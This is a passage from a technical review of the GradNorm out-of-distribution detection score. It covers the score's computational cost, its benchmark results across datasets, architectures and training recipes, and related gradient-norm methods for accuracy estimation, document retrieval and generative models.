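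Even GradPCA uses only the last layer by default, where the gradient is again redundant given the layer's input h. The paper describes the scalar it differentiates as either the mean logit or the largest one. For the mean over C classes, every row of the gradient matrix is h/C. For the largest logit, the predicted class's row is h and the other rows are zero.

Several later detectors combine features and output without any gradient. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes NNGuide, which compares an image's features with those of its nearest training images and scales the result by the network's confidence. Seleznova and colleagues describe two others. DML splits the largest logit into a norm and a cosine similarity and reweights them, and NCI projects the centred features onto the weight vector of the predicted class. Apart from the bias, a logit equals the length of the class's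 weight vector times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. It therefore already includes the size of the features, so U times Energy counts that size twice.

### Two million derivatives or two sums

The last-layer gradient has about two million entries, which take up 8.2 MB per image as 32-bit numbers, or 1.6 GB for a batch of 200. The closed form multiplies the sum of 2,048 absolute features by the sum of 1,000 absolute deviations. These 3,048 numbers take up about 12 KB per image.

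Both calculations take little compute compared with running the network. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) puts a forward and backward pass through a ResNet-18 at about 5.4 billion operations. That network has 512 features, so forming its last-layer gradient and adding up the absolute values takes about a million operations. GradNorm is slow in practice because of the way software computes gradients.

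Automatic differentiation was built for training, where each weight needs only one derivative for the whole batch, so it adds the images' gradients together. A detector needs each image's gradient separately, because the individual norms can't be recovered from the sum. For example, the gradients (3, −1) and (−3, 1) each have an L1 norm of 4, but they sum to (0, 0).

The simplest remedy is to process the images one at a time, as the detectors library does for the last layer. This keeps only one image's gradient in memory at a time, but a batch of 200 images requires 200 small backward passes in sequence, on hardware designed for parallel work.

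With PyTorch 2.0 or later, the pytorch-ood library computes the gradients for a batch of images in parallel. It defines a function that returns the gradient for one image and uses `vmap` to apply it to the whole batch. With older versions, it loops over the images and runs the entire network for each one.

The documentation recommends that users who want only the last layer freeze all the other parameters. But the parallel code computes the gradient of every parameter and applies the user's filter afterwards, so freezing appears to save work only in the older loop. A user who follows the advice could still run a full backward pass and store every layer's gradients, even though two sums would give the same number.

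### The cost of using every layer

The gradient norm for the whole network has no closed form as simple as U · V, so computing it requires a backward pass. At each layer, this pass computes the error to send to the layer below and the derivatives with respect to that layer's weights. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so the forward and backward passes together should take around three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone. The software must also keep every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them, whereas ordinary prediction can discard them along the way.

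Storing a separate gradient for each image increases memory use. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so one image's full gradient takes 100 MB, and a batch of 200 needs 20 GB. A smaller batch needs less memory but reduces parallelism. Goodfellow's shortcut would avoid storing the separate gradients, but it doesn't work for convolutions.

Recent measurements give an idea of the time involved, although none includes GradNorm. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) ran a ResNet-50 on one image at a time, with and without TENT, which adapts the network to each input with a backward pass and a weight update. *Grad Detect* (2026) uses gradients from every layer of the language model Qwen2.5-3B to detect wrong answers. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared Energy on a ResNet-18 with ODIN, which backpropagates to the pixels and then needs another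 forward pass. Seleznova and colleagues timed GradPCA and MSP on a ResNetV2-50 for ImageNet.

| Method with gradients | Time without gradients | Time with gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 304 s | 716 s | 2.4 |
| Grad Detect | 45 ms | 92 ms | 2.0 |
| ODIN | 18.4 ms per batch | 89.3 ms per batch | 4.9 |
| GradPCA | 2.1 ms per image | 7.8 ms per image | 3.7 |

The times for TENT and Grad Detect are the best guide to how long a norm over all layers would take, at least for one input at a time. Grad Detect spent 38 of its extra 47 ms on the backward pass, and restricting it to the last five layers cut the total time to 68 ms. TENT normally updates only the normalisation layers, so it skips many of the weight derivatives that a full gradient norm requires.

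GradPCA's slowdown on ImageNet is weaker evidence of how much time backpropagation takes, because Seleznova and colleagues attribute most of it to the projection, which involves a much larger matrix than on CIFAR. With the same architecture on CIFAR-10, GradPCA processed 2,654 images per second and MSP 2,831, a difference of 6%.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues timed many detectors on a ResNet-50, using a batch of 200 ImageNet images and a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. They averaged five runs and excluded data-loading time. In their discussion, they describe MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct, which clips large activations, as fast, and give RotPred, ASH, KNN and CIDER as examples of methods that can be orders of magnitude slower. They don't mention GradNorm in that discussion.

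The timings for ASH suggest caution with any such ranking. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and then computes an ordinary score, with no backward pass. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* timed three versions of it and found them only 2% to 4% slower than Energy. Differences in networks and hardware are unlikely to turn a few percent into orders of magnitude, so the implementation is the likelier cause. GradNorm's measured time could likewise depend on whether the implementation runs a loop of 200 backward passes, computes a full gradient for every layer, or computes only two sums, even though all three rank the images identically.

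## 2022 to 2026: results across benchmarks, architectures and training recipes

Huang and colleagues reported gains for GradNorm on every network they tried, but they had used the same test sets to choose parts of its design. Later benchmarks compared it with many other scores, on networks and OOD sets that its designers had not picked. It performed fairly well on some ImageNet classifiers but close to chance on CIFAR-10.

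### OpenOOD v1.5

For this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K, they used one pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision. Each table cell gives AUROC in percent, first for the near-OOD sets and then the far-OOD sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
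|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |

On CIFAR-10, GradNorm did better than only one of the other nineteen post hoc detectors, on both near-OOD and far-OOD detection. Its results also varied more between training runs that used the same recipe. The standard deviation of its far-OOD AUROC over the three runs was 3.22 points, compared with 0.43 for MSP.

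ImageNet-1K is the only benchmark of the four where GradNorm beats either baseline. On the far-OOD sets it leads MSP by five points and Energy by 0.8, and ranks sixth among nineteen post hoc detectors. On the near-OOD sets it trails both by about three points and ranks thirteenth. ASH reaches 78.17% on the near-OOD sets and 95.74% on the far-OOD sets. Huang and colleagues had found a lead of 3.57 points over Energy on ImageNet, so their result holds here only for far-OOD images, and with a smaller lead.

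GradNorm improves relative to MSP as the number of classes grows. Its far-OOD AUROC is 33 points below MSP's with 10 classes, 9 below with 100, 6 below with 200 and 5 above with 1,000. The last two results are easier to compare because ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD sets. MSP's AUROC falls from 90.13% with the 200-class ResNet-18 to 85.23% with the 1,000-class ResNet-50, while GradNorm's rises from 84.26% to 90.25%. However, the network and its training also change, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

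### Why the CIFAR-10 results disagree

The original paper gave GradNorm an average AUROC of 93.12% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than Energy. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20, 64 features | ResNet-18, 512 features |
| Training | 100 epochs | 100 epochs, three runs |
| OOD sets | SVHN, LSUN (crop), Places365, Textures | Near: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet. Far: MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
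| Energy, AUROC | 92.59 | 87.58 near, 91.21 far |
| GradNorm, AUROC | 93.12 | 54.90 near, 57.55 far |

The choice of OOD sets can't explain the whole gap, because SVHN, Places365 and Textures appear in both the original average and OpenOOD's far group. GradNorm's original average on these three sets must have been at least 90.8%, which assumes it scored 100% on LSUN (crop). Its OpenOOD average on them was at most 76.7%, which assumes it scored 0% on MNIST. The gap on the shared sets is therefore at least 14 points. OpenOOD's version of Places365 omits 1,305 images that overlap with CIFAR classes, but that should make detection easier.

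Energy's results also suggest that the far-OOD test was not much harder. Its AUROC there is only 1.4 points below its original average, while GradNorm's is 35.6 points below. A fault in the benchmark's code seems unlikely, since the same framework gives GradNorm a respectable result on ImageNet-1K. GradNorm also did well on Igoe and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, so the score can work with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The remaining explanations are the network and the way it was trained.

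#### Testing the saturation explanation

One possible explanation is that the output term V saturates, so the feature term U determines the ranking. With ten classes, V can't exceed 1.8, and a network with 95% accuracy probably gives most ID images a value close to that. If an ID image has a top probability of 99%, an OOD image has one of 80%, and every other class has less than 10%, their V terms are 1.78 and 1.40. The OOD image then gets the higher GradNorm score if its U is at least 28% larger, whereas MSP ranks the two correctly regardless of U.

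This explains how U can outweigh V, but not why U makes detection so much worse. V ranks confident predictions in the same order as MSP, so V alone should have an AUROC of roughly 88% to 91% on these networks. Multiplying V by U lowers that by more than thirty points.

The results also limit how good U can be. If an ID image beats an OOD image on both U and V, it must beat it on their product. The share of pairs where this happens is at least AUROC(U) + AUROC(V) − 100%, so

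AUROC(U) ≤ AUROC(U · V) + 100% − AUROC(V)

Substituting MSP's AUROC for V's gives a limit of 66.9% for near-OOD and 66.8% for far-OOD. U alone reached at least 88.6% on the CIFAR-10 network of Igoe and colleagues. If V does behave like MSP, the feature norm must be a much worse detector on OpenOOD's ResNet-18s than on that network.

The rest of the explanation is an inference. If V were completely saturated, GradNorm would rank images by U alone, so U would have the same AUROC as GradNorm, about 55% to 58%. Measuring U and V separately on the OpenOOD networks would show how close V is to saturation.

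The ImageNet results are one reason to doubt that saturation alone explains GradNorm's performance. With 1,000 classes, V barely falls when ten classes share the probability, so U should have even more influence than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet predictions are generally less confident, which partly offsets this, but saturation gives no reason to expect GradNorm to do so much better on ImageNet. More plausibly, saturation makes U more influential, and whether that helps depends on the network. It did help on the original paper's ImageNet network.

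It is unclear why U fails on the ResNet-18. A possible reason is that the last block's feature norms can be poor detectors, as *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* found. But ResNet-18 differs from ResNet-20 in both depth and width, and the training recipes may differ too. Training both networks with both recipes would separate the effect of architecture from that of the recipe.

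### When altered images count as in-distribution

The results above treat only ordinary photographs of the known classes as ID. In a second test, which they call full-spectrum detection, Zhang and colleagues also treat three other sets of images of those classes as ID, so a detector that rejects them makes an error. These sets are ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, ImageNet-R, which has images in other styles, and ImageNet-V2, which has newly collected photographs.

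The table gives AUROC in percent for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |

On near-OOD images, GradNorm starts behind the other two methods but ends ahead of them, because it loses about 10 points while MSP loses 15. On far-OOD images, it ends 11 points ahead of MSP.

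The insensitivity of V may help here, because a blurred or stylised dog can make a network spread its probability over several breeds, which lowers MSP but hardly changes V. This would explain GradNorm's smaller losses, though the benchmark doesn't test it. The near-OOD result is still poor in absolute terms. MOS, which retrains the last layer, scores 66.17%.

### The same architecture with different training

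GradNorm needs no retraining, but its results depend on how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues show this by repeating the full-spectrum test on ResNet-50s trained with six kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images. The cells give near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent, and the last column gives classification accuracy on the ordinary and altered ID images together.

| Training | GradNorm | MSP | Accuracy |
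|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.70 / 83.49 | 60.79 / 72.32 | 54.35 |
| StyleAugment | 65.27 / 81.62 | 62.09 / 74.37 | 55.44 |
| RandAugment | 63.27 / 76.08 | 61.36 / 72.07 | 55.57 |
| AugMix | 67.10 / 81.29 | 63.14 / 74.62 | 57.46 |
| DeepAugment | 65.66 / 76.27 | 63.51 / 75.40 | 57.82 |
| PixMix | 61.07 / 70.00 | 62.51 / 73.47 | 57.27 |
| RegMixup | 61.86 / 79.98 | 61.32 / 72.87 | 55.55 |

All six recipes improve accuracy but make GradNorm worse on far-OOD images. Its far-OOD AUROC ranges over 13.5 points, compared with 3.3 for MSP. With PixMix, GradNorm falls behind MSP on both groups. PixMix blends training photographs with fractals and other patterned pictures while keeping the original label, so it may teach the network to produce strong features for patterned images. That would raise U for some of the far-OOD sets, particularly Textures, but the averages don't show whether this happened.

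On near-OOD images, four of the six recipes improve GradNorm, and AugMix adds 4.4 points. A recipe can therefore improve GradNorm on one kind of OOD image and worsen it on another. Some of these changes may also come from the altered ID images, since a network trained on distorted photographs should handle corrupted ones better.

#### Fifty-six versions of ResNet-50

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, testing 21 post hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The networks include the original 2015-style baseline and versions trained to resist adversarial images, pre-trained with self-supervised or contrastive methods, or trained with augmentation or newer recipes for higher accuracy. None had been optimised for OOD detection. The eight OOD sets are OpenOOD's five for ImageNet, two sets of small greyscale images (MNIST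 and Fashion-MNIST) and a collection of synthetic images.

GradNorm is the only gradient-based detector in the comparison. Krumpl and colleagues count it among the weaker performers and report that, like ASH, ReAct and several other detectors, it gets its best, or nearly its best, results on the baseline network. They attribute this to researchers having developed these methods on networks with standard training and fitted them, perhaps unintentionally, to the features such networks produce.

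Detection did not reliably improve with network accuracy. Averaged over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the baseline, then declined slightly. A network trained with AugMix had 77.63% accuracy and an average AUROC of 89.72%, while one trained with torchvision's newer recipe, TorchVision 2, had 80.92% accuracy but an average AUROC of only 74.33%.

In an analysis of variance, the type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the network by itself 10% and the detector by itself 7%. The interaction between network and detector explained another 21%, more than those two separate effects combined. The ranking of detectors on one ResNet-50 therefore only weakly predicts their ranking on another, even when both are trained on the same data.

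#### What the newer recipes do to U and V

Krumpl and colleagues also measured the features of four of these networks. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, reduced the features' variance and average norm. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced both slightly more. With TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques, the norms fell sharply and the share of near-zero activations rose more than a hundredfold.

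GradNorm depends on how U differs between ID and OOD images. Halving U for every image would leave the ranking unchanged, so smaller norms alone are not a problem. In the baseline network, the average activation is nearly constant across features for ID images, but lower and more variable for OOD images from iNaturalist. A ResNet-50's features are never negative, so U is their sum, and lower average activations mean a lower average U. GradNorm relies on this pattern, which changed progressively with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2.

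ReAct also depends on these activations, and its FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 16.75% with the baseline recipe to 40.46% with MixUp, 58.51% with CutMix and 88.55% with TorchVision 2. When the largest logit was the score, FPR95 rose from 30.62% to 57.70%, 70.93% and 77.52% respectively, so the network's outputs also became less informative. These results give an idea of the possible damage to GradNorm, but the figures don't transfer directly because GradNorm combines features and outputs differently.

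The labels used in training suggest how V might change. Label smoothing, which is part of TorchVision 2, replaces the usual label y with a mixture of y and the uniform distribution u:

y′ = (1 − ε)y + εu

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the training loss splits into two parts:

H(y′, p) = (1 − ε)H(y, p) + εH(u, p)

The second part of the label-smoothing loss has the same gradient as GradNorm's loss. Label smoothing therefore trains the network to reduce GradNorm's loss on ID images, even though GradNorm relies on that loss having a large gradient on them. The total loss is lowest when p equals y′, where V is (1 − ε) times its maximum. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, V is then 1.80 instead of 2.00. Training does not use OOD images, so nothing holds their outputs to the same limit. However, a lower V for ID images does not by itself prove that GradNorm ranks ID and OOD images less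 accurately.

MixUp's labels should affect V much less. A training image that is 60% dog and 40% car has a target of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for car. An output that matches this target has an MSP of 60%, but V is still 1.996 for a 1,000-class network. If MixUp harms GradNorm on ImageNet, the cause is therefore more likely to be its effect on U, or on outputs for OOD images, than the splitting of probability between classes on ID images.

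### Wider networks and transformers

The architecture can matter even within one family. When Google's BiT-S network widens from 101x1 to 101x3, which triples the number of channels in each layer, GradNorm's FPR95 rises from 55.84% to 66.20%. The extra features make U larger, but multiplying every input's score by the same factor would not change the ranking. The extra width must therefore change how well U or V separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, or how U and V combine, and FPR95 alone is not enough to tell which.

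Zhang and colleagues compared several strong detectors on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The transformers were about five points more accurate but gave no clear improvement in OOD detection, and ASH and ReAct did much worse on them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post hoc methods suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them for those networks.

#### How LayerNorm changes the feature norm

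GradNorm has a specific reason to be affected. In a ResNet, an image that activates the features weakly has a small U. A ViT, however, applies layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, just before its classifier. For a vector a with mean ā and standard deviation s, the result is

h_j = γ_j(a_j − ā)/s + β_j

The gains γ_j and offsets β_j are learned during training and are the same for every image. If all the gains are 1 and all the offsets are 0, the squares of the d features sum to d, so the feature vector has the same L2 norm for every image.

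The L1 norm can still vary, but it no longer measures how strongly the image activates the features. Consider three vectors before and after LayerNorm:

| Vector a | Sum of a | h after LayerNorm | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | 3.27 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) | 3.27 |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4.00 |

The second vector is half as strong as the first, but LayerNorm makes them identical. The third has the same total as the first but a larger U after LayerNorm because its values are more evenly spread. U therefore measures evenness after LayerNorm. With learned gains, it also depends on which features are active, because the gains weight some features more than others.

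The features can now be negative, and a strongly negative value raises U as much as a strongly positive one. In a ResNet, U made intuitive sense because a positive activation could be read as the presence of some familiar feature, but that reading no longer applies directly. If U is nearly constant across images, GradNorm reduces to V and loses whatever the features had added. U can also make the ranking worse if it varies for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

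Swin transformers apply LayerNorm at each position in the image and then average over the positions. The averaging lets the norm vary again, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Two positions with features (1, −1) average to (1, −1), which has U = 2. If the second position has (−1, 1) instead, the average is zero. U therefore depends on how much the features agree across positions. A close-up of a single texture might have unusually strong agreement and so a large U, whereas an OOD image is supposed to have a small one.

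Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* reports that feature norms differ greatly between ID classes in SwinV2-B, and that in some networks OOD inputs have larger feature norms than ID inputs. Suppose an ID image has U = 10 and V = 1.9, and an OOD image has U = 14 and V = 1.5. V ranks them correctly, but their GradNorm scores, the products of U and V, are 19 and 21, so GradNorm ranks them incorrectly. Reversing the effect of U would help on such a network but hurt on an ordinary ResNet, and without OOD examples it would be difficult to know which to do.

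#### A more favourable result on transformers

Not all transformer results are bad for GradNorm. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a ViT pre-trained and then fine-tuned. The ID sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. The study divides six OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model of images and text.

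The study also varies the training, including VGG-13 trained with three methods that give the network a way to signal uncertainty. One trains an extra output to estimate the probability of the true class, another provides hints in exchange for a penalty, and the third adds an option to abstain. The study trains each version several times and groups the scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best.

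Its main metric, AUGRC, measures the risk of accepting a wrong or OOD input, averaged over all acceptance rates. The OOD comparisons leave out ID images that the network misclassifies, which makes the metric easy to relate to AUROC. If a share π of the inputs is OOD and there are no ties,

AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

For a given test set, π is fixed, so AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as the AUROC between correctly classified ID images and OOD images. The rankings, but not the values, can therefore be compared with those from OpenOOD.

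On VGG-13, Energy and several scores that use distances or angles between features reached the top group most often. GradNorm was not among them. On the ViT, GradNorm was in the top group for far-OOD images when Tiny ImageNet was the ID set. That is one of twelve combinations of ID set and OOD distance, so the success is modest, but it shows that the score can still be useful on a transformer.

A change to the features made GradNorm more competitive on the ViT. For each class c, the procedure finds the directions in which that class's training features vary most. It then replaces the feature vector of a test image with its projection onto the directions P_c of the predicted class:

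ĥ = P_c P_cᵀ(h − μ_c) + μ_c

Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of the class. Using ĥ instead of h improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons and put it in four top groups instead of one. The study suggests that the projection removes directions left over from pre-training that have little to do with the new classes. However, the resulting detector differs from the published GradNorm and needs the training data to compute the means and directions.

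#### Neural collapse as a possible explanation

The study relates these differences to neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class often cluster near their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the classifier's weight vectors line up with them. One measure of alignment, which is zero when the weights and means align perfectly, ranges from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT, so the convolutional networks are much closer to full collapse. The study finds that gradient-based scores tend to be more competitive when collapse is weak.

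This fits GradNorm's failure on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks, if those networks had collapsed as VGG-13 did. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure collapse, and the link between collapse and detector rankings is a correlation. GradNorm also doesn't have to fail on collapsed features. If all ID images had nearly the same U and V, the score would still work well as long as OOD images had smaller values.

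The Tiny ImageNet result is also hard to reconcile with one of the objections to U, that GradNorm is unreliable when norms differ between classes. The lengths of the ViT's class means, measured from the overall mean, varied by about 20% on Tiny ImageNet, more than on any other ID set, yet this was the one where the unmodified score reached the top group. The objection may still hold, because U is measured from zero rather than from the overall mean. Pre-training could also explain the result, since Tiny ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet and the ViT had trained on ImageNet before the study fine-tuned it.

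## 2023 to 2026: gradient norms with other losses and for other tasks

GradNorm's loss needs a softmax over a fixed list of classes. Several later scores also measure the size of a parameter gradient but compute it from a different loss, which extends the idea to document search, image generation and text. Most of them return to the earlier interpretation, in which a large gradient suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

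### Estimating accuracy without labels

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) introduced GdScore in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*. It gives one number for a whole unlabelled test set, and a high number means that the classifier is probably making many mistakes. The test images belong to the classes that the network knows, but they look different from the training images, for example because they are corrupted or come from another hospital. The procedure has four steps:

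1. Run every test image through the network.
2. If the top probability exceeds 0.5, use the predicted class as the label. Otherwise, draw a label at random from the C classes.
3. Average the cross-entropy over all the images and take its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights.
4. Compute the L0.3 norm of that gradient.

The random labels stop the method from treating doubtful predictions as correct. For the teapot's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the derivatives at the logits have an L1 norm of 1.2 if the label is the predicted class. With a random label, the norm is 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, averaging 1.5. The derivative at logit k, averaged over the random labels, is p_k − 1/C, the same as in GradNorm. GdScore therefore uses the predicted class as the target for confident images and, on average, the uniform target for the rest.

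The last-layer gradient norm for one image still splits into an error term and a feature norm, but the norm for a whole test set doesn't, because GdScore averages the gradients before taking the norm, and they can cancel. Suppose a two-class network gives 80% to class A for an image with features (2, 1), and 80% to class B for one with features (1, 2). Each gradient has an L1 norm of 1.2, but their average has an L1 norm of 0.4.

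Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound of the familiar form, in which the norm is at most the average of (1 − p_y) · ‖h‖, where p_y is the probability of the true class. (For the L1 norm, the exact value for one image is 2(1 − p_y) · ‖h‖₁, so the printed bound seems to lack a factor of two.) A large norm must therefore come from errors or large features, but a small norm doesn't rule out either, because the gradients may have cancelled. The bound covers only norms of order 1 and above, whereas the experiments use order 0.3.

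The experiments use R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, to measure how closely each score follows true accuracy across many shifted test sets. The table gives results for a ResNet-18. Dispersion is a forward-pass score that measures how far apart the mean features of the predicted classes are.

| Training data | Average MSP | Dispersion | GradNorm | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.972 |
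| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.670 | 0.966 | 0.894 | 0.971 |
| Office-31 | 0.470 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
| Office-Home | 0.795 | 0.453 | 0.848 | 0.876 |
| Entity-30 | 0.570 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Living-17 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.942 | 0.949 |

GdScore beats both forward-pass scores on all seven datasets, but another forward-pass score does better on Office-31. Counting the images whose confidence clears a threshold learned from the training data gives an R² of 0.843 there. GdScore's R² on Office-31 also depends heavily on the 0.5 cut-off. It is 0.495 if every image keeps its predicted label, 0.685 with a cut-off of 0.4 and 0.114 with a cut-off of 0.8. On CIFAR-10 it stays between 0.959 and 0.972.

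Xie and colleagues conclude from the comparison with GradNorm that OOD detection and accuracy estimation need different tools. Their results support this only weakly, since GradNorm's R² is within 0.03 of GdScore's on five datasets and higher than average MSP's on all seven. The opposite direction of GradNorm's relationship with accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, because R² ignores sign. Like GradNorm, GdScore doesn't need backpropagation. Its gradient is the average of the error vector times the feature vector over the test set, which can be computed from the stored outputs and features with a single matrix multiplication.

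### Documents that a search system will fail to find

A dense retriever is a search system that turns every document and query into a vector, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings lie closest to the query's. It may place documents on new subjects badly, and the operator may learn of this only when searches start to fail. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, try to predict such failures before the documents enter the index and before anyone has searched for them. Their score, GradNormIR, uses the loss that usually trains these systems:

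L = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ))]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between a query and a relevant document, each s_j is the query's similarity to an irrelevant document (a negative), and τ is a temperature, usually 0.05. The loss is a cross-entropy with the candidate documents as classes.

A new collection comes with neither queries nor relevance labels, so Ko and colleagues make their own:

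1. Treat the document as a query, after setting a random 2% of its last hidden state to zero.
2. Find its nearest neighbours in the collection and treat the eight closest as relevant.
3. For each of the eight, pick as negatives the four documents most similar to it from outside the pool of near neighbours.
4. Compute the L2 norm of the loss gradient over all the retriever's parameters, once for each of the eight, and average the results.

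A high average means the document is unfamiliar. Step 1 assumes that a small disturbance won't change the neighbours of a document the retriever represents well.

The loss and the error at the similarities are large when the retriever can hardly separate the closest documents from the next closest. If the relevant document has a similarity of 0.80 and the four negatives have 0.60, the relevant one gets 93% of the softmax probability, but it gets only 27% if the negatives have 0.78. The similarities could be this close because the subject is new, or because the collection holds hundreds of similar documents on a subject well covered in the retriever's training data. The experiments don't separate these causes.

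The gradient norm of a retriever doesn't split into two factors, even at the last layer. A classifier has a separate weight vector for each class, but a retriever uses the same weights to embed the query, the relevant document and the four negatives. Its gradient is the sum of contributions from all six texts, which can reinforce or cancel one another.

Ko and colleagues tested four retrievers on ten collections from BEIR, a standard search benchmark. They flagged a document if its score exceeded the average for 3,000 documents from a dataset that all four retrievers had trained on. They then measured how often the flagged documents appeared among the first 100 results for the benchmark's real queries. The table shows this retrieval rate in percent, averaged over the collections. Lower is better, because a good detector flags documents that searches miss. "Layerwise" is a forward-pass score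 that compares a document's activations with those of familiar documents at every layer, and it flags the same number of documents.

| Retriever | All documents | Flagged by Layerwise | Flagged by GradNormIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 73.48 | 70.31 | 65.03 |
| Contriever | 66.06 | 63.89 | 61.46 |
| E5 | 70.00 | 68.33 | 65.59 |
| GTE | 73.55 | 71.74 | 68.62 |

The gradient norm outperforms the baselines on all four retrievers, but the advantage is uneven. With BGE, about three-quarters of it comes from two of the ten collections, Climate-FEVER and DBPedia. The baselines don't include the loss value computed on the same sampled documents, which would be the most direct comparison using only a forward pass. It is therefore unclear how much the gradient adds to the sampling procedure.

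Ko and colleagues call a whole collection OOD if more than half its documents are flagged, a cut-off they chose using results on the same benchmark. The rule is a rough guide to where searches fail. It marks seven of the ten collections as OOD, including SciFact, where Contriever already finds 98.25% of the relevant documents, but not Climate-FEVER, where Contriever finds only 72.40%.

The share of flagged documents works better for comparing retrievers. The retriever with the lowest share was the best of the four on five collections and within a point of the best on four others. On the remaining collection, FiQA, its recall was 78.51%, compared with 83.25% for the best retriever. In another test, the ten collections arrived one after another. Retraining Contriever on only six of them, chosen with GradNormIR, gave better search results from the sixth collection onwards than retraining it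 on every collection.

This takes a lot of computation because each document needs eight gradients over the full network. On four GPUs, 15,000 documents took two and a half hours with Contriever, compared with six minutes for the retrieval step. Scoring only a random tenth of the documents gave similar retrieval rates on the four large collections where this was tested.

### Generative models and the case for separate layers

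The likelihood that a generative model assigns to an image can fail badly as an OOD score, even though the model learns the distribution of its training images. Models trained on CIFAR-10 tend to assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced this with Glow, a network that computes exact likelihoods, and with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. They then tried the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights, which needs no artificial label because the model predicts the image itself.

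They give a mathematical reason to prefer the gradient. The likelihood of an image depends on how its pixels are encoded. If an invertible function T converts x to t, then

log p(t) = log p(x) − log |∂T/∂x|

Converting the first twenty CIFAR-10 images from one colour system to another shifted their likelihoods by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. For comparison, the average likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 1.07 bits per dimension. The shift from conversion depends on the image but not on the model's weights, so the parameter gradient is the same in either encoding.

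They measure each layer separately, so that layers with large gradients can't hide the others. The norms of distant layers were only weakly correlated, so each layer can add information. Their detector computes f_j, the squared L2 norm of the gradient in layer j. It then fits a normal distribution to log f_j for each layer, using held-out training images, and scores a new image by how far its norms lie from the usual values:

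S(x) = Σ_j (log f_j(x) − μ_j)² / (2σ_j²)

A high score means the image is likely OOD. Multiplying all the gradients in a layer by ten shifts log f_j and μ_j by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged, so no layer dominates merely because its gradients are larger. The square makes an unusually small gradient count as much as an unusually large one, so the detector would also work if OOD images had smaller gradients, although Dauncey and colleagues expected larger ones.

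The score is based on the Fisher information metric, which measures a gradient relative to how much each parameter's gradient normally varies. Storing the required matrix for Glow's 44 million parameters would take about 7,700 terabytes. Treating the matrix as a multiple of the identity within each layer reduces the metric to a squared L2 norm per layer.

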